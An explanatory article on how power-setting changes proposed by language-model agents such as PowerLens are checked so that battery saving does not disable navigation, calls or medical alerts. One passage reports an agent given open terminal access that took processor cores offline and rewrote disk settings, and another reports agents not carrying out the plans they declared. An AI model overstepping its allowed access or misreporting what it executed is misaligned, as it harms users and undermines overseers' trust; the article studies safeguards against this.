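# Checking device setting changes made by language models, so that power saving does not disable functions users need

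## How can saving power disable something a user depends on?

Software can change many settings on a phone or laptop, such as the brightness of the screen, whether the Wi-Fi radio is on, how the device works out its position, and how fast the processor runs. Many of these settings affect how long the battery lasts. Language models can now change settings too, either at a user's request or, in research systems, without one. A model told to save battery may switch off a radio that a navigation app is using, or turn down an alarm that someone needs to wake up. Checking such changes means comparing each one, before the device applies it, with what the user needs the device to do at that moment.

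Saving power conflicted with users' needs before language models existed, because most power saving in software works by taking something away. Siemers (2024) explains in *Characterizing and Detecting Battery Saver Bugs in Android Applications*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that the screen, the processors and location (above all satellite positioning, or GPS) are among the parts of a modern phone that use the most power. Software can dim the screen, which makes it harder to see, or use GPS less, which makes the position less precise. It can also delay work that seems able to wait, so that the processor sleeps longer but finishes the work later. These changes matter when they affect a needed function, which is something the user relies on at that moment, such as positioning during a drive.

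### What one navigation session uses

Navigation makes a good example because it leans on so much of the phone at once. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PowerLens*, describe a research system of the same name in which a language model manages the power settings of an Android phone. It controls 18 of them:

- display: brightness, refresh rate (how often the screen redraws each second), screen timeout, dark mode and auto-rotation
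- connections: Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile data, location mode and NFC, the short-range radio for contactless payment
- computing: the policy that sets processor speed, the number of processor cores in use, and a limit on background processes
- sound: separate volumes for media, notifications, ringtone and alarms
- automatic syncing of data

Turn-by-turn guidance uses hardware behind all five groups. The first two columns below follow Feng and colleagues' list for a single session, and the third lists a setting that could disable each part.

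| Part of the phone | What navigation uses it for | A saving that withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Finding the current position | Location mode set to "saving" or off |
| Mobile and Wi-Fi radios | Downloading maps | Mobile data or Wi-Fi off |
| Screen | Showing a bright map | Low brightness, short timeout |
| Speaker | Voice prompts | Low media volume |
| Bluetooth radio | Hands-free audio | Bluetooth off |
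| Processor | Computing the route | Slower processor policy, fewer cores |

Feng and colleagues count 13 of the 18 settings as active during such a session. They name a high refresh rate and background syncing as things a phone can safely reduce during a drive. Location updates leave much less room for savings. Google's *Optimize location for battery* uses a mapping app as its example of software that needs frequent, accurate updates with very little delay. Android once offered a location mode named "battery saving", which relied on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks and left GPS off, according to Android Police's *Android P feature spotlight* (2018). That mode may be adequate for a weather forecast, but it is poorly suited to telling a driver which exit to take. Android 9 reduced the user's menu to on and off, though PowerLens still uses four values: off, device only, saving and high.

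### Ordinary power saving

Battery saver mode is the least selective way to save power, because a single switch changes many settings together. HTC and Samsung shipped such modes in 2011 and 2012, and Google built one into Android in 2014. According to Android Authority's *Did you know One UI 7 has even smarter battery-saving features?* (2025), these modes usually reduce background activity, delay notifications from apps that the phone treats as non-essential, dim the screen and turn off location services. Samsung splits its mode into separate switches, including one that caps processor speed at 70% and one that turns off 5G. Google's *Power management* notes that each manufacturer decides exactly what its battery saver restricts, so the details vary.

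In the standard version of Android 9, battery saver could disable location whenever the screen was off, and it cut background apps off from the network. A cyclist recording a ride with the phone in a pocket would lose the GPS track. Siemers reports that the makers of Strava and Ride with GPS, two apps that record rides, began warning Android users to turn battery saver off.

Android normally turned GPS off in Doze, a deep-rest state for phones that nobody is using. Battery saver could later put a phone into Doze much sooner, while its owner was still carrying it around. The Android Open Source Project's *Don't disable GPS in Doze until the device is stationary*, a change to Android's code, says the result "interferes with navigation". The two features caused this problem only in combination, and the change fixed it by keeping GPS available until the phone stopped moving.

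Another fix changed what battery saver does to location by default. Google's *Enum LocationPowerSaveMode* lists several options, including switching off all positioning when the screen is off, switching off only GPS, and keeping positioning only for the foreground app, the one the user has open. Montgomery, in *Update the default location mode for Battery Saver*, moved the default away from the first of these, initially for internal testing, and cited power tests in which the change altered days of use by less than 1%. If that figure is typical, the old default had been depriving people of maps and ride records while saving almost no battery. Later defaults, visible in a copy of Android's code that e Foundation publishes, keep location working for foreground apps. In one of the scenarios Feng and colleagues use to motivate their system, a phone below 20% charge dims its screen and throttles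 GPS in the middle of a drive. On a phone that keeps the newer defaults, the GPS throttling should not happen while the map is open.

Other limits apply to individual apps, even when battery saver is off. Doze begins when a phone has been unplugged and still for a while with its screen off. Android then suspends network access and postpones scheduled work until a maintenance window, a short break in which overdue tasks run. These windows become less frequent the longer the phone stays idle. Google tells developers that Doze also delays standard alarms (in Android, an alarm is any timed wake-up that an app has scheduled). Alarms of the type meant for alarm clocks still fire, because the phone leaves Doze shortly before they are due. Whether a reminder sounds on time can therefore depend on which of several similar commands its programmer chose.

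Android also sorts apps into standby buckets by how recently and how often the owner uses them. In Google's current table, an app in the "frequent" bucket can trigger two alarms an hour. An app in the "rare" bucket gets one alarm an hour and no background network access, and one in the "restricted" bucket gets one alarm a day. Since Android 8, Google has also limited background apps to a few location updates an hour. According to Samsung, its devices restrict the background work of an app that is draining the battery and has not been used for about three days, which Samsung calls putting the app to sleep. After 16 days without use, an app enters deep sleep and cannot send notifications or update until the user opens it.

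All of these schemes treat recent use as a proxy for importance. This is reasonable for games and shopping apps, but it fails for any app designed to stay in the background until something goes wrong.

Exemptions can keep an app running despite power-saving limits, but somebody has to know about them. Google lets apps that keep people safe ask users for an exemption from Doze. Samsung owners can mark an app as "never sleeping", and Samsung's *How to manage sleeping apps on a Galaxy phone* mentions messaging and navigation as services that need to run in the background. However, the Android Open Source Project's *Power management* strongly advises against exempting third-party apps, since each exemption loses some of the battery savings.

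Siemers searched Google's documentation, public bug reports on GitHub and programmers' questions on Stack Overflow, and found 57 relevant items describing 13 distinct problems with battery saver. Loss of background networking drew the most reports, twelve. Other problems included alarms that did not fire and scheduled jobs that did not run. Siemers rated most of the 13 as major or critical. One of the two critical problems came from dark mode, which battery saver turns on because dark pixels use less power on many screens. The change of colours can make an app's current screen restart, and an app that has not saved its state may then crash or lose the user's data, which would be hard to guess from the setting's name. The thesis covers only standard Android and leaves out faults caused by a single manufacturer's additions, so phones in daily use probably have more problems.

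### Missed glucose alerts

The best-documented harm comes from medicine. On February 5, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people who use diabetes devices that some users had not received, or had not heard, safety alerts on their smartphones. The devices include insulin pumps and continuous glucose monitors, which measure blood sugar through a sensor on the body. Many of them rely on a phone app to alert the user. The FDA wrote that a missed alert may lead to severe low or high blood sugar, diabetic ketoacidosis (a condition in which the body lacks the insulin to use sugar for energy) and death.

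Several of the causes in the notice are the power-saving features described above. The FDA lists apps that enter "deep sleep" after a period without use, and people who switch on battery saver and later forget to switch it off. It also says that device makers may tell customers to disable Low Power Mode, Adaptive Battery (Android's system for ranking apps by use) and standby mode. Other causes are unrelated to the battery: missing notification permissions, "do not disturb" and focus modes, operating system updates that the medical app does not yet support, and new earphones or car audio that change the volume of alerts or stop them. The notice establishes that a phone setting can silence a medical alarm without the owner noticing, but it cannot show how much of the harm came from power saving, because it gives no number of cases and does not divide them by cause.

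These cases involved fixed features and settings that people had chosen themselves, not changes made by a language model. The FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month and after every system update or new accessory. With monthly checks, someone could still go as long as a month without low-glucose alerts. A driver whose map freezes notices within seconds and can change the setting back, but a missing glucose alert is hard to notice because users also get no alert on nights when their glucose stays normal.

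### What a language model adds, and what it risks

Battery saver makes the same cuts whatever the user is doing. Feng and colleagues give two examples of automatic features that also fail to adjust. Adaptive Battery treats a food delivery app the same way whether the user is tracking an order or has not opened the app for days, and the software that sets processor speed cannot distinguish the load of a video call from the load of background indexing. In a preliminary study, they put the power wasted by settings that ignore the user's activity at 19 to 50%, compared with the ideal settings for each activity.

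A language model can close part of that gap because it can read what is on the screen and has general knowledge of how people use their phones. If the screen shows a map with turn-by-turn directions, the model can infer that the user is navigating, leave GPS and brightness unchanged, and lower the refresh rate instead. If the user is reading the news, it can lower both the refresh rate and the processor speed. The context is the system's estimate of what the user is doing, together with the state of the device, such as the battery level. The plan is the list of setting changes that the model proposes at one time.

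The same freedom lets the model make mistakes that a fixed mode would not. It may propose a value that the device does not have, such as a refresh rate of 75 on a phone that offers 30, 60, 90 and 120. This error is milder because software can catch it by looking up the permitted values. The model may also propose a valid value that breaks something, such as turning location off during navigation, which a list of permitted values cannot catch. Feng and colleagues examined unchecked plans from several models and found that more than 20% of the proposed changes had one of these two problems, even with leading models. The paper dates from March 2026 and its main system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may well do better. But GPS uses a lot of power, so turning it off will still be a way for a model to follow an instruction to save power.

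Fixed features behave the same way every time, so when battery saver interfered with navigation, programmers could find the fault, change a few lines of code and ship the repair to everyone. A language model writes a new plan for each situation, and the 18 settings of PowerLens allow more than 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. Nobody can test them all beforehand, so each plan needs its own check when the model proposes it.

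### Assistants that already change settings

Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) announced a Windows settings agent for Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI. Users describe in their own words what they want to change, and the agent covers hundreds of settings. Its language model, Mu, is small enough to run on the computer itself. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) reports a score of 0.738 for Mu on the settings task, against 0.815 for a model ten times its size, and notes that even "Increase brightness" is ambiguous when a computer has two monitors. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Exploring Windows Settings* still described an agent that only suggests changes. The user has to press an Apply button to make a change and can undo it afterwards.

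On Android phones, Google's assistant Gemini changes settings on request. As of May 2026, Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* listed battery saver, volume and screen brightness among the settings Gemini can adjust. Gemini can also cancel or delete alarms. A user can combine actions in one request, and one of Google's examples sets the media and notification volumes and turns on battery saver. For somebody with a glucose monitor, that request could involve two of the causes in the FDA's notice.

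With both products, the user starts the change and knows it is coming. But PowerLens acts without a request, whenever the user switches to another app and, by default, every five minutes. Nobody would press Apply that often, so software has to check the changes instead.

### Rules, checkers and two kinds of error

A rule is a condition that a plan's settings must satisfy in a given context. For example, location must stay at high accuracy while a navigation app is in use. The checker is the part of the system that compares the plan with the rules and then approves, corrects or rejects it.

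A checker can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful change that it approves, such as turning off GPS while someone is driving, so that they pass their exit. A false block is a harmless change that it stops. For example, it might keep GPS at full accuracy for someone reading on the sofa because a navigation app is still open from the journey home. A checker that refuses every change never misses but saves no power, and one that approves every change has no false blocks but doesn't protect users.

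Between those extremes, stricter rules generally reduce misses but cause more false blocks, and how many false blocks are worth accepting to prevent one miss depends on the function. A false block uses some extra battery, though sometimes very little, as Montgomery's power tests suggest for location. The effects of a miss range from a dim screen to an unheard glucose alarm. Saving battery also matters, because a phone that dies halfway through a drive can't give directions.

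## How does a language-model power manager check a change before applying it?

PowerLens works in decision cycles. In each cycle, it reads the phone's state, proposes a plan, checks the plan against its rules and applies it. Feng and colleagues give the example of someone browsing Instagram on a phone with 60% of its charge left. PowerLens lowers the screen brightness from 1600 to 1200, on a scale that runs to 4096, and turns off Bluetooth. It calls a language model four times during this cycle, but only one of those calls checks the plan.

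### From opening an app to a plan

Opening Instagram starts a cycle, as does any other switch of app or the five-minute timer. In the first step, ordinary code rather than a language model compares the current value of every setting with the value PowerLens recorded at the end of the previous cycle. If a value has changed and PowerLens did not change it, the code treats the change as the user's and creates a user lock, which stops PowerLens from changing that setting again during the same session in the app. This step comes first so that a new plan does not undo a correction the user has just made, such as turning the brightness back up after the last plan dimmed the screen too far.

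In the first call, the model identifies the user's activity from a structured description of the screen, the state of the device, and a list of apps from the past hour. It returns a general label such as navigation or reading, a narrower description of what the user is doing within the app, and a rating of how much an interruption would matter. PowerLens organises its rules by type of app and activity, so an error at this stage can lead the checker to apply the wrong rules.

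The second call writes the plan. The component that makes this call is the planner (Feng and colleagues name it the Policy Agent). Its prompt contains the activity, the device's state, any user locks, preferences learned from earlier sessions, the rules, and a list of what the phone can do. The prompt asks for a plan that maximises battery life while preserving the user's experience. The planner returns a list of changes, each with five fields. The Instagram plan has two changes:

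| Field | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Screen brightness | Bluetooth |
| Action | Set | Disable |
| Value | 1200 | False |
| Priority | High | Low |
| Reason | Down from 1600, within the rule's limit of 2000 | Unused during browsing |

The other actions are Enable, Keep, Lock and Defer. The fixed format gives the checker an exact setting and value to look up, unlike a sentence such as "dim the screen a little".

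The reason field is less trustworthy because the planner may get it wrong. The planner writes it for the log and for later analysis of the user's preferences. For example, Bluetooth can look unused while someone browses Instagram, even though the phone is receiving readings from a glucose sensor. The checker receives the reasons along with the rest of the plan, so a plausible but false reason might influence its verdict.

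### Two questions about each change

The third model call checks whether each change in the plan sets a value that is possible on this device and whether the change breaks a rule.

PowerLens answers the first question using its device profile. When a user installs PowerLens, it surveys the phone and saves this profile, a file that lists each setting it can adjust, the valid range or options, and the commands that change it. For example, brightness has a range of 0 to 4096, and the processor speed policy has three options: powersave, schedutil and performance.

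Each phone needs its own profile because the same number can mean different things on different phones. Android's *Settings.System*, a reference page for programmers, describes brightness as a number from 1 to 255. A brightness of 1200 is outside that range, but on the phone Feng and colleagues used, it is a little under 30% of the maximum. The opposite error is harder to catch. A language model that relies on general knowledge of Android might propose 200, which is 78% of the documented maximum but only about 5% of the test phone's. Since 200 is a possible value on both scales, it passes the first question, and the user gets a very dim screen unless a rule sets a minimum. PowerLens makes this mistake less likely by including the profile in the planner's prompt as well as the checker's.

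A profile can also go out of date. According to Android, an administrator (such as a work phone's IT department) can cap the screen timeout. If the administrator sets the cap after PowerLens has surveyed the phone, the profile will list timeouts the phone no longer allows.

The second question is whether a possible value would be harmful. PowerLens has hard rules, which a plan must never break, and contextual rules, which apply only during a detected activity. One hard rule forbids turning location off during navigation. In the Instagram example, 1200 is below the limit of 2000 and no rule forbids turning Bluetooth off, so the checker approves both changes.

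Checking each change separately can miss conflicts between changes. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model tunes the settings of Linux servers. In the paper's tests, an older tuner without a language model set a processor's minimum speed to 70% and its maximum to 10%. Each value is valid alone, but together they are contradictory. On a phone, turning off either Wi-Fi or mobile data during a video call may be harmless if the other stays on, but turning off both ends the call. Feng and colleagues define their rules over the state of the phone after the whole plan has taken effect, which would cover this case, although they describe the check as evaluating each change.

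### Correcting a value or rejecting it

When a change fails either question, the checker corrects it to the nearest allowed value or rejects it.

Correcting an invalid value to the nearest valid one keeps some of the planned saving, but the nearest value is not always clear. For example, a proposed refresh rate of 75 is halfway between the test phone's options of 60 and 90. The nearest value can also work against saving power. If the planner mistakenly proposes a brightness of 5000, the nearest valid value is 4096, the phone's brightest setting, which uses the most power.

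Rejecting a change leaves the setting as it was, which is safe only if the existing value was acceptable. Suppose PowerLens switched location to its "saving" mode while the user was reading, and the user then opens a map. If the checker rejects a new plan's change to turn location off, location stays in "saving" mode and navigation still lacks an accurate position. Correcting the value to "high" would fix this, so correction is often safer than rejection for rules that require a function to be working.

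*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) takes a stricter approach. It turns a language model's plans into data-processing programs, and if any part of a plan fails its checks, it rejects the entire plan without trying to repair it. On a phone, this would be wasteful, since one invalid volume level would also cancel a valid reduction in brightness. But approving only part of a plan is also risky. If a plan turns Wi-Fi on and mobile data off, and the checker rejects only the Wi-Fi change, the phone may end up with no connection.

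A final check after all corrections would catch such cases. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, has one. Its *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that components that can modify a request run first, and components that can only accept or reject it run afterwards, so that they check its final state. The pseudocode that Feng and colleagues publish for PowerLens goes directly from its check to writing commands, without a second pass.

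### Why the planner also needs the rules

PowerLens gives the planner the rules and then checks its plan against them in a separate step, which Feng and colleagues describe as a two-stage defence. If the rules were given only to the checker, the planner might keep proposing to turn off GPS during navigation, and with every rejection the phone would save less power than it could have. A planner that has been given the rule can lower the refresh rate instead. But an instruction in a prompt only makes a bad proposal less likely, so the checker still has to examine the plan.

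In the main version of PowerLens, planning and checking are not fully independent, because the same model does both and relies on the same label for the user's activity. If the activity is labeled "reading" when the user is navigating, both stages will use the wrong rules. Ordinary code could do the checking instead, but it would also need a correct label.

### From approved changes to commands

The fourth model call translates the approved changes into shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. For the Instagram plan, it writes one command that sets the brightness to 1200 and another that disables Bluetooth. Some settings need more than one command, such as the refresh rate on the test phone, which takes three coordinated commands to change.

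Feng and colleagues separate the call that writes the commands from the check because a single call doing both could reject a change in its written reasoning and still include the command for it, or produce reasoning that justifies an exception. In PowerLens, the call that writes the commands receives only approved changes, so a rejected change never appears in its input. This input is about 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 2,500 for the check.

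Even with this separation, the phone runs commands that a model writes after the checker has approved the plan, and those commands can contain new mistakes. The model might drop a digit and set the brightness to 120, disable Wi-Fi instead of Bluetooth, or write only two of the three commands for the refresh rate. Android has also moved several settings, including those for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and airplane mode, from one internal table to another, so a model that learned from old examples might write to the wrong place. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the commands differ from the approved plan. Such errors are probably rare with two simple changes and a low-randomness setting for the model, but PowerLens runs dozens of cycles a day.

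A language model may not follow its own plan, even a good one. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write a plan and then carry it out step by step. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the agents completed all the steps in the planned order in only 28 to 45% of runs, depending on the model. One model followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. PowerLens should fail far less often, because it translates a short list in one go, whereas these agents were reacting to changing web pages.

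The commands run with root access, the highest level of privilege on the phone. According to Android's *System and kernel security*, normally only the core of the operating system and a few essential services have it. PowerLens needs root access for some of its settings, such as switching processor cores off, but even an ordinary app can change the brightness if the user grants it permission. Some of Android's protections apply even to root, including one that prevents permanent changes to the operating system, but they don't block a command that sets the alarm volume to zero, because software can legitimately make that change.

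Root access also lets a mistaken command affect much more than the 18 settings in the device profile. When Liargkovas and colleagues gave an agent open access to a terminal on a database server, it took processor cores offline and rewrote the disk access settings. The model in PowerLens has a much narrower task, but the published design includes no check of its commands before they run.

### What confirms that the commands match the plan?

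*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) suggests that having another model read the commands before they are applied would be unreliable. Language models in that study were poor at judging from the text alone whether two commands did the same thing, partly because changing a single option can produce a very different result. Accuracy rose to 95% when the researchers ran the commands and had a model compare the outputs. Newer models may read commands better, but a command's effect is still stronger evidence than its text.

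After running the commands, PowerLens reads the phone's settings again to confirm that the changes worked and to detect cases where Android has overridden them. If the brightness should be 1200 and this read-back shows 120, software can spot the error immediately.

However, the pseudocode does not include that comparison. It saves the new readings as the baseline for the next cycle and logs the approved plan, but it has no step for handling a mismatch. If the actual software works the same way, a brightness of 120 becomes the new baseline, the next cycle finds no difference from it, and the error goes unnoticed until the user sees a dark screen. The fix would be easy because PowerLens already has both the approved plan and the new readings. It should compare all 18 settings, including those the plan did not change, since an extra command could have changed one of them.

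*ClawMobile* (Du, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that checks the state of the phone after every action and continues only when it matches the intended state. Otherwise the agent waits, tries again or chooses another method. Feng and colleagues list delays of one to two seconds for Bluetooth and up to three for location mode, so an agent that reads a setting back too soon could mistake a change still under way for a failure.

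Even a careful read-back shows only the value Android has stored, which may differ from what the hardware is doing. For example, Android's documentation lists a vibration setting that software can change without affecting whether the phone vibrates. Brightness can differ from the planned value even after a successful command, because Android may adjust it at any time in automatic mode. In the next cycle, the power manager might then wrongly treat that adjustment as a change by the user.

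A more direct solution is to have ordinary code write the commands instead of a model. In PlanCompiler, once a plan passes its checks, code assembles the program from prewritten templates and copies in the plan's values exactly. TuxBot's model also has no direct access to the operating system. It proposes values, which code checks and writes through a fixed set of interfaces. If a write fails, TuxBot keeps the previous configuration recorded as the current one. It restores the original settings when the session ends.

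The same method should work for PowerLens, since its device profile already contains the commands for each setting. Code could insert the approved number into the stored command, and the three commands for the refresh rate could form a single template. Someone would have to test the templates on each type of phone, but an error in a template would be the same every time, so it would be much easier to find.

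### When the checker approves nothing

If the checker rejects every change, PowerLens skips the command-writing call and applies what Feng and colleagues call a conservative default, though they do not list its values. Nothing else triggers this fallback in the pseudocode. If the checker approves one change out of five, PowerLens applies that one and leaves the other four settings alone. The fallback also does not run when a command fails during execution.

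Another problem, though a small one, is that the pseudocode does not read the phone's settings after applying the fallback. If the fallback changes any settings, the next cycle could treat those changes as the user's and lock them for the rest of the session.

### The cost of one cycle

Feng and colleagues measured the four model calls separately:

| Model call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time | Cost |
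|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the activity | 2,049 | 162 | 1.9 s | $0.0010 |
| Write the plan | 2,226 | 712 | 5.9 s | $0.0025 |
| Check the plan | 2,518 | 76 | 2.4 s | $0.0009 |
| Write the commands | 614 | 174 | 2.0 s | $0.0006 |
| Total | 7,407 | 1,124 | 12.2 s | $0.0050 |

The check accounts for about a fifth of the time and slightly less than a fifth of the cost. Feng and colleagues assume 80 cycles on a typical day, which cost about 40 cents in total. These cycles also use about 0.5% of the battery's daily capacity, which is small compared with the savings the team reports.

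The 12.2-second delay may matter more than the cost. The phone keeps its old settings until the cycle finishes, so a driver who switches from a news app to a map could spend the first 12 seconds with the location mode PowerLens chose for reading. The delay can also make an approved plan out of date. Someone might open Instagram, then answer a video call ten seconds later through Bluetooth headphones, just before PowerLens turns Bluetooth off. The pseudocode does not check whether the same app is still open before it runs the commands. A line of ordinary code could discard the plan if the user has switched apps.

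## How is "navigation must keep working" written as a rule?

A plan contains only settings and values, so a checker cannot compare it with the sentence "navigation must keep working". Someone has to translate the sentence into a condition on settings, such as "location mode is high", and decide when that condition applies. Feng and colleagues write the rules of PowerLens in propositional dynamic logic, a notation that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to reason about what programs do.

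### What is true after a plan

Ordinary propositional logic describes a single situation using statements that are true or false, such as "the battery is low". Dynamic logic can also describe what will be true after a program has run. Some programs can end in more than one way, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* explains that the formula [π]φ means the statement φ is true in every situation that running the program π could lead to.

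For a power manager, the program π is the plan, and the situation consists of the open app, the battery level and the value of every setting. If φ is "location mode is high", then [π]φ means that location mode will be high once the phone has made all the changes in the plan. A checker can work out whether this is true without changing anything on the phone.

A rule usually has the form A → [π]φ, which means "if A is true now, φ will be true after the plan π". *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced statements of this kind so that programmers could prove what a program would do, rather than only test it on examples. If A is false, the rule counts as true whatever the plan does. A navigation rule therefore does not help a driver whose phone has failed to detect that navigation is under way.

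The formula covers only the end of the plan. If a plan turns Wi-Fi off and then mobile data on, the phone ends up with a connection and satisfies a rule that requires one, but a video call could drop between the two commands. Turning mobile data on first would avoid the gap. Hoare also points out that such formulas assume the program finishes. If a command fails partway through the plan, the rule guarantees nothing, so the phone still needs to read its settings back afterwards.

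### Checking by substitution

Propositional dynamic logic can describe programs with choices, tests and loops, which makes it hard to reason about in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding whether a formula can ever be true may take time that grows exponentially with the formula's length. A plan is much simpler because it is only a list of assignments, such as "brightness := 1200", where := means "set to".

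Under Hoare's rule for assignments, a condition will be true of a variable after an assignment if it is already true of the value being assigned. To check whether "brightness ≤ 2000" will be true after "brightness := 1200", software replaces "brightness" with 1200 and tests whether 1200 ≤ 2000.

de Lima and Herzig (2014), in *Tableaux for Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments*, study a version of the logic in which the basic programs are sets of assignments, and anything a program does not mention keeps its value. They note that every formula without loops reduces to ordinary propositional logic. The reduced formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but this does not happen with a plain list of fixed values. The whole check takes three steps:

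1. Copy the phone's current settings.
2. Overwrite the copy with the values in the plan.
3. Test whether the rule's condition is true of the copy.

In de Lima and Herzig's logic, a set of assignments can give each variable only one value. Feng and colleagues also define a plan as a set of changes, but their definition allows two changes to the same setting. If a plan set location to "high" in one line and to "saving" in another, the result would depend on which command ran last. A checker should reject such duplicates before it tests any rules.

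The textbook logic also has no numbers. It could treat "brightness ≤ 512" and "brightness ≥ 1600" as two separate true-or-false statements, but it could not show that they contradict each other. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses a richer logic with numbers and comparisons built in. Platzer designed it for machines such as cars, whose speed changes continuously between control decisions, but it handles assignments by the same substitution as the textbook logic. Strictly speaking, the PowerLens rules need this kind of logic because they compare numbers. The difference hardly matters when a checker tests one plan, because every value is known, but it does matter when checking whether two rules can conflict.

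### The two published hard rules

Feng and colleagues publish two hard rules as formulas. With the names spelled out, they are:

- **Navigation:** the open app is a navigation app → [π] (location mode ≥ 3)
- **Low battery:** battery < 10% → [π] (brightness ≤ 512)

The number 3 comes from Android's codes for location mode. Android Developers' *Settings.Secure* lists them as 0 for off, 1 for sensors only, 2 for battery saving and 3 for high accuracy. Since 3 is the highest code, "at least 3" allows only high accuracy.

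The codes do not run from worst to best, however. Mode 1 uses the phone's own GPS receiver without help from networks, so it is better for navigation than mode 2, which leaves GPS off. Someone who wanted a more lenient rule and wrote "location mode ≥ 1" would therefore allow the worse mode as well. (Since Android 9 no longer distinguishes codes 1 to 3, the rule may protect less than it appears to.)

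The low-battery rule forces the phone to save power by capping brightness at 512 out of 4096, or 12.5% of the scale. It does not directly protect any function, but PowerLens treats it as a hard rule, just like the rule that protects navigation.

### A plan that fails

Suppose a driver is following directions in Google Maps with 45% of the battery left. The planner proposes switching location to mode 1 and lowering the refresh rate to 60.

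| Setting | Now | Plan | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location mode | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Refresh rate | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Brightness | 2400 | No change | 2400 |

Google Maps is a navigation app, so the navigation rule applies. The checker substitutes 1 for location mode and tests whether 1 ≥ 3, which is false, so the plan fails. PowerLens corrects a failing value to the nearest one that complies, which here can only be 3. The corrected plan passes, because 3 ≥ 3. The low-battery rule does not apply at 45% battery. The lower refresh rate breaks neither rule, so the phone still saves some power.

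This correction may be a false block. On an open road, GPS alone might have been accurate enough, and mode 1 would have kept it running. But without help from networks, a phone can take longer to find its first position, and a driver who has just set off needs that position quickly.

The rule can also be violated when the plan does not mention location. Suppose location is still in mode 2 from an earlier reading session, and the planner proposes only a lower refresh rate. Location will still be in mode 2 after the plan, but the rule requires mode 3 or higher. A checker that examines the proposed changes one by one misses this, because none of them concerns location. To satisfy the rule, the checker has to add a change that the planner did not propose.

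### Rules for video and meetings

Feng and colleagues describe their contextual rules in words. Video apps must keep a refresh rate of at least 60, so that playback looks smooth, and meeting apps must keep their network connection and a minimum media volume. As formulas, these could be:

- **Video:** the user is watching a video → [π] (refresh rate ≥ 60)
- **Meeting:** the user is in a meeting → [π] ((Wi-Fi is on or mobile data is on) and media volume ≥ m)

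The video rule excludes only the test phone's lowest refresh rate, 30. In the meeting rule, m is the minimum volume, on a scale from 0 to 160. m should be high enough for the user to hear the other people, which depends on the room and on whether the user is wearing headphones.

"Keep the network connection" could mean several things. The formula above requires at least one radio to stay on. A stricter version would keep on whichever radio is carrying the call, since switching networks mid-call can interrupt it. The strictest version would keep both radios on, which wastes power.

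The choice affects how often the checker blocks harmless changes. Feng and colleagues give "cutting mobile data during video streaming" as an example of breaking a hard rule. If that rule requires mobile data to be on, it also blocks the change for someone watching a film over Wi-Fi, who would not notice it. A rule that required either Wi-Fi or mobile data would allow the change.

### Testing the final state

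The next two cases follow from the PowerLens paper's rules but do not come from the paper itself. In the first, a plan ends the video call by turning off both Wi-Fi and mobile data, which were both on at first. The meeting rule requires at least one to stay on.

| Changes tested | Wi-Fi afterwards | Mobile data afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi off | Off | On | Pass |
| Mobile data off | On | Off | Pass |
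| Both together | Off | Off | Fail |

A checker that tests each change against the phone's current settings approves both, because each test assumes that the other radio stays on.

Testing changes separately can also block a good plan. Suppose only Wi-Fi is on, and the plan is to turn Wi-Fi off and mobile data on because the user is leaving the house. Turning Wi-Fi off fails the test by itself because it would leave the phone with no connection, but the two changes together would keep the phone connected.

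A checker could instead test the changes in order, updating its copy of the settings after each one. This would catch the plan that turns both radios off, since the second change would fail. But it would still block the switch from Wi-Fi to mobile data if the plan listed "Wi-Fi off" first. The rule [π]φ applies only to the final state, so checking it avoids both errors.

Separate tests are enough for some rules. The two published hard rules each limit a single setting, so no other change in the plan can affect the result. The checker must still test settings that the plan does not change. For rules that offer alternatives, such as "Wi-Fi or mobile data", the checker must always test the final state.

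They also make correction harder. When both radios are off, turning either one back on satisfies the meeting rule, and both choices are equally close to the original plan. The better choice is the radio carrying the call, because keeping it on avoids an interruption. PowerLens collects connectivity as part of the device state, so a rule could use it.

### When the low-battery rule dims the map

The second case is a driver navigating in bright sunlight with 8% of the battery left. Brightness is at 3000, about 73% of the scale. Because the driver needs to see the map, the planner leaves brightness unchanged and saves power elsewhere.

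The low-battery rule now applies. The checker substitutes 3000 for brightness, finds that 3000 ≤ 512 is false, and corrects the value to 512. The location rule passes because location mode is still 3. The final plan satisfies both published hard rules, but the driver may be unable to read the map at that brightness.

Feng and colleagues criticise ordinary battery savers for this same fault, using the example of a phone that dims its screen during a drive, and they present PowerLens as a system that would keep the screen visible. They also give outdoor navigation as a case where a language model should know not to reduce brightness. Below 10% battery, however, their checker causes the harm because its rule overrides the planner's good decision.

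The violation rate would not reveal the problem, because it counts broken hard rules and dimming the map breaks none. It would even count leaving the map bright as a violation. The energy savings that Feng and colleagues report for low-battery navigation come from runs at 15%, where this rule does not apply.

The rule still helps the phone last until the end of the drive. At night, a brightness of 512 may be comfortable, and some drivers can manage with voice prompts. But it is a mistake to apply the same limit to every activity and treat it as a rule that must never be broken.

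### Ranking rules that conflict

The two published rules do not contradict each other, because a phone can have both high-accuracy location and a dim screen. Adding a rule to keep the map readable, such as a minimum brightness of 1600 for navigation in daylight, would create a contradiction. At 8% battery, brightness would have to be at least 1600 and at most 512. No value satisfies both limits, so "correct to the nearest compliant value" could not be applied.

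One solution is to add an exception to the low-battery rule, so that the rule applies only when the open app is not a navigation app. This is easy to understand, but the rule soon needs more exceptions. People also need a readable screen when they show a train ticket to an inspector or use the phone's camera outdoors.

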